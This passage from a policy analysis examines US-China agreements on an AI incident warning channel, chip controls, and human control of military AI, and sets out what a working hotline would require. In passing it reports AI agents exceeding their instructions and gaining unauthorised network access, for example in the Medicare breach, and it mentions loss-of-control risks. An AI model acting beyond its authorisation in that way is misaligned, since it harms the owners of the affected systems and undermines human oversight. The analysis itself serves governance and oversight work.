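Much of the remaining wording in the two texts is almost identical, including the sentence welcoming two giant pandas to Atlanta. Officials had probably negotiated a common draft. If so, the texts are better evidence of agreement than two independent recollections would be, and the differences between them are more likely to be deliberate.

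The difference in names may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, but a government that wanted to avoid giving a warning could exploit it. If a fairly simple AI system caused a blackout, American officials could claim it was not a "super intelligence" incident, while Chinese officials could point to a text that covers AI incidents of any kind. The dates also differ, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

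What both texts omit is more serious. They do not specify:

- what counts as an incident, or how much harm it must cause or threaten;
- which offices would staff the channel, and whether someone would always be on duty;
- how soon a government must give a warning, and what the warning must contain;
- whether the other government must reply, keep the information secret or hold off retaliating while it investigates.

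*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out the missing trigger when the White House released its text. The Chinese document also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the document does not specify which line officials should use if an AI incident involves a military system.

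### November's speech and chip rule

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes him directly. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. The countries were still establishing the incident channel more than six weeks after agreeing to it.

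China's September text does not mention testing before release, so this agenda item is still only an American expectation. The United States would also start from an awkward position because it has not yet published its own testing framework.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Earlier controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule restricts this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy under licence, and they had ordered few.

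Bessent argued that safety talks could continue alongside this competition. In principle he is right, since two governments can race to build better models and still want to know whether an intrusion was an accident. But Chinese officials have to judge the speech and the rule together, and the rule is stronger evidence of American priorities because it requires the United States to give up more.

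### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions of the agreement. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

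A promise to involve a human in "any" military decision is very different from a promise to involve one in major operations. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor might react too slowly. Such a gun would break the first promise but not the second. A commander who approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds without reading it might satisfy either promise.

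The Chinese readout does not record a military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On AI, Global Times reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's position rather than a joint commitment, and it concerns all AI. It is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

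The White House does not appear to have published its own readout. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military understanding in the written statements released after the talks. Frudd (2026) asked the White House about the agreement for *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* but got no reply before publication. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", shortly after he rejected "globalist" regulation of AI while in Shenzhen.

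The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement but rests on weaker evidence. Both governments put the same commitment in writing in 2024, whereas in 2026 the US treasury secretary described an agreement in an interview and China published something vaguer. If a Chinese drone attacked a target without human approval next year, Washington would struggle to show that Beijing had promised anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

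Military planners in both countries, however, want to make greater use of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wanted AI so that it could decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones. Neither plan rules out human control, but each will make other governments question how much remains.

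It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as promised. By 17 November neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported two days later that the two sides would settle the channel's details "in the coming days". Neither government appears to have announced a session in the days after the summit. Officials may have met privately, and either government could count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange", since neither text defines the word.

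Trade diplomacy moved faster. The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments can convene and publicise a new body when they want to.

### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn another about an incident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has no federal rule of this kind, and developers covered by California's law report to the state. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline in Washington would not have helped during that time unless the company had told the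 US government. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly, but the rule may not cover a company whose agent causes an incident on someone else's network.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Chinese officials discover that an American AI agent has entered a government network, and they think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington warns Beijing of 80% of the accidents it knows of, and sends a false warning in 30% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. The table gives the probability that Beijing should then assign to an accident.

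| What Washington learns from its companies | If a warning arrives | If no warning arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every accident | 73% | 22% |
| Half of all accidents | 57% | 46% |

If Washington hears of every accident at home, a warning from it is quite reassuring to Beijing, and silence is alarming. If Washington hears of only half, Beijing learns little either way, because a company may not have reported the accident. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a channel would carry little information without domestic reporting rules. A good channel is also dangerous in one way, because once a government expects warnings, a missed one could make an accident look like an attack, even if the cause was only that an official was asleep.

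The two governments also need a shared threshold for sending a warning, and specialists do not yet agree on one. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many warnings and give staff practice, but officials might start to ignore the warnings. With a high threshold, the channel could go unused for years and then have to work perfectly the first time it is needed.

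*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, tries to avoid both problems. It proposes a narrow, voluntary channel for technical information, with regular exchanges between emergencies to keep staff in practice. The channel would handle shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by outsiders and loss of control. Attacks attributable to a state would be handled elsewhere.

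That last rule is hard to apply at the start of a crisis, when the government under attack does not yet know who or what is responsible. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, worries that one country could then mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two lack common criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both leaders. A channel therefore needs engineers who can explain a log file and a route from technical staff to presidents.

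The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems with nuclear accidents. They set up their hotline in 1963 under an agreement whose annex specified the equipment and cable route, and operators on both sides sent regular test messages. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The two governments agreed on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what to do next without settling their wider disputes. Nothing comparable exists for AI yet. An AI incident is harder to define, since an agent exceeding its instructions is harder to recognise than a detonation.

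Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal a weakness in an American model before the developer had fixed it. Chan suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information. This might include the time of an intrusion and the addresses the agent used, which would help the other government find the damage without revealing how the model works.

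### Unofficial dialogues

Researchers and former officials from the two countries have discussed these subjects for longer than their governments have. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, the scientists proposed red lines on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that help build weapons of mass destruction.

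Ideas from these unofficial meetings can reach government because some participants advise officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has led an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government. Participants in unofficial discussions raised both human oversight of weapons and warnings about dangerous models before these ideas reached the presidents. But the same ideas were also circulating in ministries, military journals and the press. Neither government has said its text came from an unofficial dialogue, so the influence of these meetings is plausible but unproven.

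Unofficial contact is easier to defend as a way to keep Americans and Chinese talking when official talks stop. Asia Financial reported that semi-official exchanges on nuclear weapons had resumed while official arms talks were stalled. The Chinese academics who took part told their American counterparts that Beijing's policy had not changed and that Western assessments of its arsenal were exaggerated. The Americans could at least ask follow-up questions, but the academics mostly repeated their government's position.

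### What the record shows about trust

The two governments have resumed talks on AI after each interruption, and their plans have become more practical, from a general exchange of views in Geneva to a warning line. They evidently see some value in avoiding a misunderstanding. That requires little trust, because a warning line would be useful even to enemies who expected each other to race.

China's reaction to the chip rule is more informative. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 its ministries objected to the new controls, but Xi met Trump three days later and still called for cooperation on AI. The two governments may have become better at keeping disputes from interrupting their talks. But Xi had other reasons not to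 cancel, since he was hosting the summit, both sides wanted to preserve the trade truce, and chips matter less to Beijing than Taiwan does.

Some of what American officials say will make Beijing doubt the warnings it is supposed to receive. Frudd quotes Bessent as claiming in his CNBC interview that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models. Only months earlier, American companies' agents had caused the Medicare breach and several others. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether a government that talks this way would promptly report an American failure.

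Neither government has reported sending or receiving a warning through the new channel. There may have been no incident serious enough to warrant one, companies may not have reported an incident, or the two governments may have handled one in secret. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, and each implies something different about trust.

Experience with other crisis lines is not encouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. The equipment worked, but China declined because it did not want to talk on those terms. Regular drills would show whether someone answers an AI incident line and understands the message, but not whether a government would admit to an embarrassing failure or whether its rival would believe the admission.
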